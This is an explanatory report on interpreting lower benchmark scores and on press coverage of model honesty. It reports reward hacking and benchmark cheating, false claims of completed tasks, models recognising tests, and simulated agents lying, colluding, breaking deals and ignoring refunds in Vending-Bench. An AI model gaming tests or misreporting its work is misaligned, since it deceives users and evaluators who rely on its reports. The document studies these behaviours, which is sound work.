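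A model can sometimes pass a broken task honestly. For instance, a test may check for a detail that the instructions never mentioned, and the model may happen to include it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro. If every broken task were impossible and the score covered the same public tasks, an honest model could get at most about 70%, so Opus 4.8 would have had to solve nearly every sound task. It more likely passed some of the broken ones, but the score doesn't show whether it did so by luck, because of lenient tests or by cheating.

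Faulty marking can also accept bad work. METR asked four developers to review 296 AI-written contributions to three software projects they maintain, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The developers would have rejected about half the solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark. Some rejections were for style, but in a meaningful number of cases the code didn't fix the problem.

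The developers also approved only 68% of the human solutions that the projects had originally accepted. Even after the researchers adjusted for this strictness, the models' approval rate was about 24 percentage points below their benchmark score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon was about 50 minutes when automatic tests graded its work and about 8 minutes when the developers did. It was the newest of the five models studied, so later models may have a smaller gap.

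Lenient tests can also penalise honesty. A model that submits a partial fix and calls it complete gets full marks if the tests miss the fault. A more honest model gets the same marks if it submits the fix with a warning, but none if it withholds the fix and explains what is missing.

VentureBeat reports that the startup Datacurve audited SWE-bench Pro's grading, caught Claude Opus exploiting a loophole in the benchmark, and released its own test, DeepSWE, with 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects. GPT-5.5 led DeepSWE with 70%, 16 points ahead of the next model, and the scores were much further apart than on other public leaderboards. DeepSWE differs in both tasks and grading, so the wider gaps don't show how much the loophole contributed to the older scores. To find that out, an evaluator would have to regrade the same submissions with the loophole closed.

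## How to interpret a lower score

Six checks can show why a model scored lower than its predecessor. It makes sense to do them in the order below, because the early ones may show that the drop isn't real.

### Ruling out a changed test or chance

The evaluator should first confirm that both models took the same version of the test in the same harness. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published with new models in one week of September. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Opus 5 scored 75.4% in Anthropic's table and 68.3% in Meta's. On AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, it scored 26.9% in Anthropic's and 50.3% in Meta's. Google's table also gave 75.4% for OSWorld 2.0, but Google had copied that number from Anthropic, so it is not an independent measurement.

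Harnesses can make a large difference to a model's score. Marie cites SWE-agent, a coding harness that improved GPT-4 Turbo's result by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model.

A new version of a test can lower every model's score. In October 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, and most models' scores fell. For this reason, Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model architectures, stores the version and date with each score. If the evaluator reruns the older model on the new version and its score falls by the same amount, the whole change is due to the test.

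The next check is whether the difference is larger than the sampling error. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that gets 60% of 3,000 questions right, that is 0.9 percentage points. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 command-line tasks. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which reduces the random variation within a task but not the variation from which tasks are in the set. For a model that solves half of the tasks, the standard error is between 3.6 and 6.2 points.

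Comparing the models task by task is more precise than comparing their overall scores. Suppose the new model fails 12 tasks that the old one solved and solves 8 that the old one failed. It solves 4 fewer tasks overall, but the standard error of that difference is √(12 + 8), or about 4.5 tasks, so chance could easily explain the drop.

### Separating abstention, cheating and lost ability

If the score is still lower, the evaluator should split both models' results into right, wrong and abstained. A model that has merely stopped guessing will have fewer right answers, fewer wrong answers and more abstentions. The split also shows the most that abstention could explain. If a model gets 8 fewer questions right but abstains on only 5 that its predecessor answered, at least 3 of the lost correct answers have another cause.

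For agents, the equivalent categories are completed tasks, admitted failures and undisclosed failures. Some harnesses make admissions easy to count. In AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects, Artificial Analysis gives the agent a separate tool for abandoning a task it considers impossible and requires it to state a reason.

The evaluator should count cheating runs separately. Suppose the old model passed 70 of 100 tasks, 10 of them by cheating, and the new one passed 63, with 1 by cheating. The score fell by 7, but honest successes rose from 60 to 62. This is evidence that the score fell because the model gave up forbidden shortcuts. It doesn't prove that the new model is more capable, because the old one might have been able to solve some of the 10 tasks honestly. Rerunning the old model on those tasks with the loophole closed would show whether it could.

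A single score often doesn't show whether a model cheated or failed honestly. In FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, Artificial Analysis gives zero to any attempt in which a scanner detects the agent looking up the solution. That is a reasonable way to rank models, but it gives cheating the same score as an honest failure. The choice of how to score cheating can matter a lot, as with METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranged from 11 hours to over 270 depending on that choice.

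The next step is a forced-answer test, in which neither the old model nor the new one may abstain. If the new model matches the old one, it has kept its ability and scored lower before only because it abstained more often. If it still scores lower, lost ability is the more likely explanation, provided the model made a real attempt at the questions. Some models keep declining when told not to, so the evaluator should also report how many questions each model answered.

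When a model is forced to answer questions it abstained on, the share it gets right also shows whether it abstained too often for a given penalty. Asking again after an abstention is a weaker test, because it gives the model extra chances. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with the model they had trained on competition mathematics with a penalty of 1. With up to 16 attempts, its accuracy rose from 87.6% to 90.3%.

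The last check uses tasks where honesty neither raises nor lowers the score. In these tasks, lucky guesses are very rare, a program marks the answers, and there is no known shortcut. Terminal-Bench 4.0 comes close to meeting these conditions because a solution must pass every test, and the tests run in a separate container that the agent can't reach. CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, is also suitable because the answers are numbers, formulas or short programs. Humanity's Last Exam is less suitable because a guess might earn a point. Benchmarks whose graders might react to tone are also less suitable.

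A model that also scores lower on these tasks has probably lost ability. If its scores drop only on other tasks, it is more likely that the model abstains more, takes fewer shortcuts, or loses marks from graders for expressing doubt. But these tasks test only some skills, and a model could keep its coding ability and still lose knowledge of history.

### Two agents and the cost of hidden failures

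Even when the cause is clear, the user has to decide which model is more useful. In an invented example, two agents attempt the same 100 tasks. Agent A completes 60 and claims to have completed those plus 30 that it failed. Agent B completes 56 and claims to have completed those plus 2 that it failed.

A's four-point lead could be chance. If the agents' results differed on only four tasks, one agent would win all four one time in eight even if the two were equally good. If they differed on more tasks, the evidence for A would be weaker still. The gap between 30 and 2 undisclosed failures is far too large to be chance.

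Suppose, though, that the four points are real. Let a completed task be worth 1, an admitted failure 0, and an undisclosed failure −k. A's work is then worth 60 − 30k and B's is worth 56 − 2k. B is better when 28k is greater than 4, so when

k > 4/28, or about 0.14.

B is the better choice if a hidden failure does more than about a seventh as much harm as a success does good. A bug that reaches customers usually does far more harm than that.

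Users can also check the claims. Suppose each check subtracts m from a model's value and exposes any false claim before it does harm. Checking every claim makes A worth 60 − 90m and B worth 56 − 58m. B's user can also skip the checks and accept two hidden failures. The table shows the value of each option when a hidden failure subtracts as much as a success adds (k = 1).

| Cost of checking one claim | A, unchecked | A, checked | B, unchecked | B, checked |
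|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 | 59.1 | 54 | 55.4 |
| 0.05 | 30 | 55.5 | 54 | 53.1 |
| 0.10 | 30 | 51.0 | 54 | 50.2 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 37.5 | 54 | 41.5 |

A is the better choice if the burden of a check is less than about 0.07. If hidden failures do so much harm that both users check everything, A remains better up to a burden of 0.125.

Some work is very easy to check. Suppose the tasks are mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify them, and each check takes effort equal to a thousandth of a proof's value. A is then worth 59.9 and B 55.9. A's false claims do no harm because the user never relies on them.

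Few checks are that reliable. A reviewer who catches 90% of false claims would still miss 3 of A's 30, which is more than B makes without any review.

### Plots of error against coverage

Each of the two agents made one fixed choice about how much to claim, whereas a plot of error against coverage shows how a model would do at many levels of caution. The horizontal axis is coverage, and the vertical axis is the share of the model's answers that are wrong. To draw the curve, the evaluator has the model answer every question and state its confidence, then removes the least confident answers step by step, recalculating the error after each step.

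The error falls as coverage falls if the model's confidence is informative. If its confidence were random, the curve would be roughly flat, because each step would remove right and wrong answers in the same proportions.

If a model becomes more cautious but knows as much as before, it moves left along its old curve. Losing ability raises the curve, so the model makes more errors at the same coverage. The curve can also rise because the model has become worse at judging its own answers, except at the right-hand end, where coverage is 100% and every answer counts, which is equivalent to a forced-answer test.

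As the penalty rose, the mathematics models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained lost more coverage for each point of reduction in error. A penalty of 1 lowered coverage by 6 points and cut the error from 11.4% to 6.7%. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lowered coverage by another 28 points but reduced the error by only 2.5 points. These results come from separately trained models, so they don't form a single model's curve.

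Some plots show wrong answers as a share of all questions. That share falls even when a model abstains at random, so it can't show whether the model chose the right questions to abstain on.

Developers usually publish only one point on each model's curve of error against coverage. If one model has both higher coverage and lower error, it is better. Otherwise the reader needs the full curves, or a judgment about how bad a mistake is.

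### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience counts errors separately from abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no web access and are told in the prompt that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model marks each answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the question asks for one decimal place and the correct answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct.

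With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions, the net score is

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

This is the usual penalty of 1 per wrong answer. The score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones.

The benchmark also has a hallucination rate, i / (p + i + a), which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. The net score therefore equals accuracy minus the hallucination rate times (100 − accuracy), so a reader who knows two of these figures can work out the third.

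The current version has 3,000 questions. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, a different model leads on each measure. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. In this table, the figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
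|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |

Carbon gets roughly 9 fewer questions right per hundred but makes 17 fewer mistakes, so its net score is higher at any penalty above about half a point per mistake. Argon must get fewer than half of the questions right, since its net score is not in the top three.

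The two rankings have sometimes differed even more. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, which implies a net score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku ranked above it, with a net score of about −6, because its hallucination rate was only 26%, even though its accuracy was 16%. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead at launch to low hallucination and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. In August 2026, by contrast, both rankings had the same top three entries in the same order, according to Artificial Analysis.

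Small gaps on the leaderboard mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 is second with a score of 48, two points ahead of Fable 5.1, but the standard error of Fable 5.1's score is about 1.5 points.

The net score has a weakness that Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models at launch. However, even the most cautious real model attempted 42% of the questions, and a score of 0 would now be far behind the leaders.

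The hallucination rate is more misleading on its own. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in August 2026, at 1%. The rate can also make a knowledgeable model look bad. A model with 90 right answers, 8 wrong answers and 2 abstentions has a rate of 80%, while one with 10 right, 18 wrong and 72 abstentions has a rate of 20%, despite making more than twice as many mistakes.

Artificial Analysis now uses both measures in its Intelligence Index, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and not hallucinating counts for 5%. With these weights, Carbon earns about 10.3 of the 15 points and Fable 5.1 earns about 8.4, while a model that never answered would earn 5. If accuracy counted for all 15 points, Fable 5.1 would lead by 10.2 to 8.8.

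### The case against excusing a lower score

When a developer truthfully reports that a model has become more honest, readers may assume that this caused its lower score, even if the developer also damaged the model's abilities. Claude Opus 4.8 was more honest than its predecessor, but it made less money in a business simulation partly because it had lost business skills. If developers can blame honesty for any lower score, no result could show that explanation to be wrong.

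The claim that honesty lowered a model's score is useful only if it can be tested. If the model scores lower because it abstains, it should give fewer wrong answers and recover the lost points when forced to answer. If it scores lower because it stopped cheating, it should still solve about as many tasks without cheating as it did before. Readers can't check the claim unless the developer publishes these figures.

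A model can also abstain too often. A lawyer who answers "I don't know" to every hard question never misleads a client but isn't much use either. Abstaining too often may even be dishonest, because a model that says it doesn't know when it has a firm, well-founded belief about the answer contradicts what it believes. Most honesty tests would miss this because they are designed to detect false claims of knowledge or success.

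Honesty tests are benchmarks too, so developers can train for them. A model could learn to abstain whenever a prompt resembles a trivia test that invites abstention, but keep guessing in ordinary conversations. Its accuracy on the test would fall and its honesty score would rise, but users would see no benefit.

Private questions offer some protection against models being trained on the test. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1 and found that public scores were only 0.2 points lower on average. The comparison will be more informative for later models, because this one was made at the new version's launch, when developers had presumably had little chance to train on its public questions. It also can't show whether a model has learned the general style of the test, because the private questions share that style.

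Private questions also would not help if the model recognises that it is being tested. Opus 4.8 was better than its predecessor at telling real coding sessions from artificial ones, and the o3 checkpoints broke promises far more often when they believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. Records of ordinary work are harder to game. An evaluator can sample them later and compare what the model did with what it told the user.

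### What developers should publish

A developer who attributes a lower score to honesty should publish enough for readers to test that explanation:

- the benchmark version, harness, grader and reasoning effort for each result, and the source of any score it didn't measure itself;
- results for the old and new models on each task, or at least the number of tasks that only one of them solved;
- counts of right, wrong, partial and abstained answers, or for agents, of completed tasks, admitted failures and undisclosed failures;
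- the number of cheating runs, and the score both with those runs counted as failures and with them left out;
- the forced-answer score, with the share of questions the model still declined;
- scores on automatically marked tasks where guessing and shortcuts don't help;
- honesty results from ordinary work, where nothing in the prompt invites the model to admit doubt.

Most of this takes little extra work, because the evaluator already has the records. Developers have good reasons to keep some questions private, but they can publish results by task number without revealing the tasks. Marie notes that Google and Meta already disclose where they got their competitors' scores.

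The most useful evidence would be a second copy of the model trained the same way but without the honesty training. Training a large model twice is expensive, but a developer could use a smaller model from the same family, or copy the large model just before the honesty training starts and continue training the copy without it. OpenAI trained such a comparison model for its work on confessions, but its blog post doesn't include task scores for either model.

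## How the press has reported honesty gains and score changes

Few people read system cards or leaderboards, so most people probably learn about a model's honesty and its scores from news articles. In coverage of four events between September 2025 and October 2026, some writers presented honesty as a selling point and others as a danger to the product. Many relied on figures from the company or tester they were writing about, and some of the mistakes in the coverage came from retelling those figures.

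### OpenAI's paper on hallucinations

In September 2025, OpenAI published its argument that language models guess because benchmarks reward guessing. McKay attributed this argument to the company in his headline, *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI*. His opening sentence closely follows OpenAI's post about the paper by Kalai and colleagues, including the phrase "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge presented the same argument as a discovery in *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*. This overstates the part about benchmarks, which the paper didn't test experimentally.

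Computerworld ran the headline "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable, Not Just Engineering Flaws". The headline contradicts the paper, which gives an example of a program that never hallucinates. Illinois Tech's library guide *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* lists both the paper and the article as references and tells students that hallucinations are inevitable.

In its coverage of the paper, IBM's company magazine reported that o4-mini seemed more accurate than a smaller GPT-5 model but was wrong 75% of the time, while the GPT-5 model abstained more and made fewer mistakes. The article left out the newer model's error rate (26%) and both abstention rates, so readers could not tell how large the changes were. It also referred to incentives for "lying", although a model that guesses usually has no firm belief to contradict.

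IBM's magazine, which isn't an independent outlet because IBM sells its own language models, interviewed Santosh Vempala, one of the paper's authors. He discussed a possible change to pretraining that would penalize "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction. He warned that researchers don't fully understand why pretraining works as well as it does, so the change might reduce overall performance, which would be a real loss of ability.

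### Whether users would abandon a cautious ChatGPT

The most pessimistic view of OpenAI's proposal came from Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, in an essay for The Conversation, which publishes essays by researchers. Live Science republished it as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. The essay explains the scoring rule correctly, including the 3-point penalty that goes with a 75% threshold, and accepts that the rule would reduce hallucinations. But Xing argues that a model following the rule would often decline to answer, and that people who are used to getting an answer would stop using it.

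Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* contrasted OpenAI's claim of a "straightforward fix" with Xing's warning about the effect on the business. Both articles repeated one person's argument, though readers who saw both might have thought that two outlets had reached the same conclusion independently.

Some evidence supports Xing. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, because it flattered users. According to Infobae, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to immediate ratings such as thumbs-up clicks. A user who reads "I don't know" has little reason to click thumbs-up, even if the alternative was a false answer. Kate Soule, who directs product management for IBM's Granite models, made a milder version of the point on an IBM podcast. She said that today's models are at one extreme, but that a model at the other extreme, which always says "I don't know",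 would not be very useful either.

However, the argument assumes that ChatGPT would apply a strict threshold to everyday questions. Kalai and colleagues proposed putting thresholds in benchmark instructions, and a developer could choose a lower one for a chat product. The model could also give its best answer and say that its confidence is low, so the user would still get an answer.

How often the model would abstain also matters. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions, but those questions are probably much harder than most everyday requests. OpenAI had already released GPT-5-thinking-mini when Xing's essay appeared.

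The Algorithmic Bridge disagreed with Xing, arguing that ChatGPT would be extremely valuable if users could rely on it to be right or admit ignorance. A study cited in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* gives this some support. It found that users were more satisfied with appropriate uncertainty than with overconfidence, though expressing some doubt is different from declining to answer. A developer could test Xing's prediction by giving a more cautious version to randomly chosen users and comparing how many users of each version remain months later. A shorter test might miss the benefit, since people need time to discover which confident answers were wrong.

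### Honesty as the selling point of Claude Opus 4.8

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, many reports presented honesty as its main selling point. Entrepreneur's headline, which began *The New Claude Opus 4.8 Just Dropped*, went on to say that Anthropic had trained the model to be more "honest". Artvoice wrote that Anthropic seemed to consider honesty more important than any single benchmark. The Indian Express and the Belgian technology site Clickx opened with the problem of confident false answers and Anthropic's attempt to reduce them.

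| | Benchmark scores | Caveats about the honesty claims |
|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneur | None | None, but it attributes them to Anthropic |
| Artvoice | Four, each with Opus 4.7's score | None, but it attributes them to Anthropic |
| The Indian Express | Two, without Opus 4.7's scores | Outside testers might give more objective results |
| Clickx | None | The model may recognise tests, and its behaviour in practice is unproven |

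All four news reports relied on Anthropic's figures, and none gave the number of wrong answers or abstentions. Only Artvoice compared benchmark scores with the previous model's. All four scores it compared had risen, so its readers would have had no reason to suspect that honesty might lower scores.

None of the four reports mentioned the fall on Vending-Bench 2. Andon Labs, which runs the test, had contrasted the model's better conduct with its lower score in a launch-day post titled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance". The post also reported a decline on another Andon Labs test, Blueprint-Bench 2. A reporter writing within hours of the announcement could easily have missed the post. A copy of a listing from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, shows a link to it with one point and no comments.

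*Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave part of the background by reporting that Anthropic had left out the business training that had contributed to dishonesty. This is more useful than just saying that the model is honest, because it identifies something Anthropic gave up.

Another possible drawback, fewer right answers on some factual questions, was harder to find because those results aren't in the system card's main table. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz remarked in his review of the model that Anthropic has a habit of leaving some benchmarks out of the main chart and discussing them elsewhere in its system cards.

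Some errors came from the journalists' own wording. Anthropic's "four times" figure described how often the model let flaws pass without comment, but Entrepreneur wrote that Opus 4.8 was about four times better at catching its own coding mistakes. If the older model left out important problems 15% of the time and the newer one 4%, the rate of mentioning them rose from 85% to 96%, an improvement of about 13%. The Indian Express wrote that Anthropic's evaluations had made the improvement possible, but the evaluations only measured it.

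Clickx reported that Opus 4.8 was more honest than Claude Mythos Preview. That was true when the models summarized code, but not on MASK. Clickx's caveat about test recognition was valuable because it gave readers a reason to doubt the honesty scores. The Indian Express ended with a broader caveat that the scores came from the company and that independent tests might be more objective.

Commentators also repeated Anthropic's modest description of the release. Willison took the title of his blog post from Anthropic's phrase "a modest but tangible improvement" and praised the company for describing a small upgrade honestly. That praise was about the company's marketing, not about whether the model had become more honest.

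### Claude Opus 5's record on Vending-Bench

Two months later, a dishonest model with a high score got much more dramatic headlines. TechCrunch reported Andon's results for Claude Opus 5 on 29 July 2026 and promoted the article on social media by claiming that the model had "lied and colluded its way" to success. LampLighter (2026) shared the article on the discussion site Drudge Retort under the title *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine*. Сизов (2026) published a Ukrainian version, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, which at one point calls GPT-5.6 Sol a company.

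Antipov (2026) reported both the score and the conduct in *Заработал больше всех — и тут же начал угрожать конкурентам*, telling Russian readers that Opus 5 had earned the most and immediately begun to threaten competitors. Miranda (2026) left the score out of the headline of *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir*, which in full says that an AI chose "to lie, threaten and betray".

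Several reports combined results from two different tests. The record balance of $11,182 came from the single-player version, while the broken agreements came from six arena games against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Inc. Russia kept the two results apart, but TechRepublic said the model set the record while competing. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), a short item based on an AI Insider article, made the same mistake.

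Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) went further, stating that Opus 5 won with a record profit of $11,182 "but only by repeatedly lying and breaking deals". That result came from a test with no competitors, so breaking deals with them can't explain it. The figure is also the final balance, which includes the $500 the model started with. Other misconduct may have helped, since Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 deliberately ignored valid refund requests in the single-player version. To show that the model could have won only by misbehaving, Andon would have to rerun it under rules that prevented the misconduct.

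In the arena, misconduct didn't guarantee success. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over the six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. But GPT-5.6 Sol was dishonest too. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty. Over all the games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke 2 and Kimi K3 broke 1.

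According to Andon Labs, Opus 5's record balance was only $245 higher than Opus 4.7's, far less than the margin of error on either result. Inc. Russia, TechRepublic and Vending Times all reported the balance without a margin of error. Andon Labs reported that by late September, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol had each beaten Opus 5's balance by more than $3,000.

Inc. Russia included the most useful caveats. It noted that the models knew they were in a simulation and that the test provides individual observations, which are too weak to compare the models' reliability with confidence. It also reported the reply of Andon's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, that people can usually tell a game from real life but nobody has shown that current models can. TechFeed compared Andon's findings with Anthropic's own evaluation, in which Opus 5 scored 2.3 for misaligned behaviour, better than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5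 and Fable 5. It suggested that the two evaluations used different methods.

The press had covered a dishonest winner before Opus 5. In February 2026, Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported Claude Opus 4.6's success, including its balance of just over $8,000, described the cartel, and cautioned that the test was only a simulation. Forming a cartel makes a livelier story than overpaying for soda, which may partly explain why Opus 4.8's fall received less attention in the reports above. But journalists wrote about Opus 4.8 from a company announcement and about Opus 5 from a tester's findings, so the difference in attention may be weak evidence of how they view honesty.

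### Less flattery and more errors in GPT-6 Luna

Infobae's headline on the October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna presents less flattery and more errors as a trade-off. All the figures came from OpenAI, but the company had described the new tone in a release note and the higher error rates in a system card addendum. By reporting both, Infobae gave its readers a more complete picture than the release note did.

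The headline's claim that the model made more factual errors has better support than its claim that the model flattered people less. OpenAI found more factual errors on every measure it used, but Infobae reported a criticism from Mixed, a specialist AI site, that OpenAI's note gave no sample conversations or comparative results for the reduction in flattery.

Infobae also gave the health scores and answer lengths for both versions, and noted that the error rates appeared only in a chart. It did not report abstentions, so readers couldn't tell whether the new version made more errors because it answered more questions or because a larger share of its answers were wrong. Infobae did not claim that the change in tone caused the errors, though a reader who saw only the headline might assume so.

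The article also reported that the update applied to people using ChatGPT without an account and to those on the free and Go plans. Plus and Pro subscribers would get the new version only after using up their allowance of the main model.

### Measuring how common each framing is

A hand-picked set of articles can't show how often the press presents honesty as a benefit or a setback. Researchers could measure this with a content analysis, in which they collect articles by a fixed rule and classify each one by the same written criteria. For example, they could collect every news report about a model from the week after its release and have two people classify each report independently, to check that the criteria are clear.

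Researchers studying this coverage would need to record whether each article reports scores and conduct together, whether it gives errors and abstentions, and who produced the figures. Comparing each article with the company's announcement or the tester's post would show which phrases the journalist had copied. Translations and rewrites would need their own category, because otherwise one TechCrunch article could count as several independent judgments.

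Researchers could test whether journalists prefer stories about dishonest winners by comparing coverage of Andon's posts about Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, because the posts came from the same tester and concerned the same benchmark. They would still have to account for the record score, since a model that comes first usually gets more attention however it behaves.
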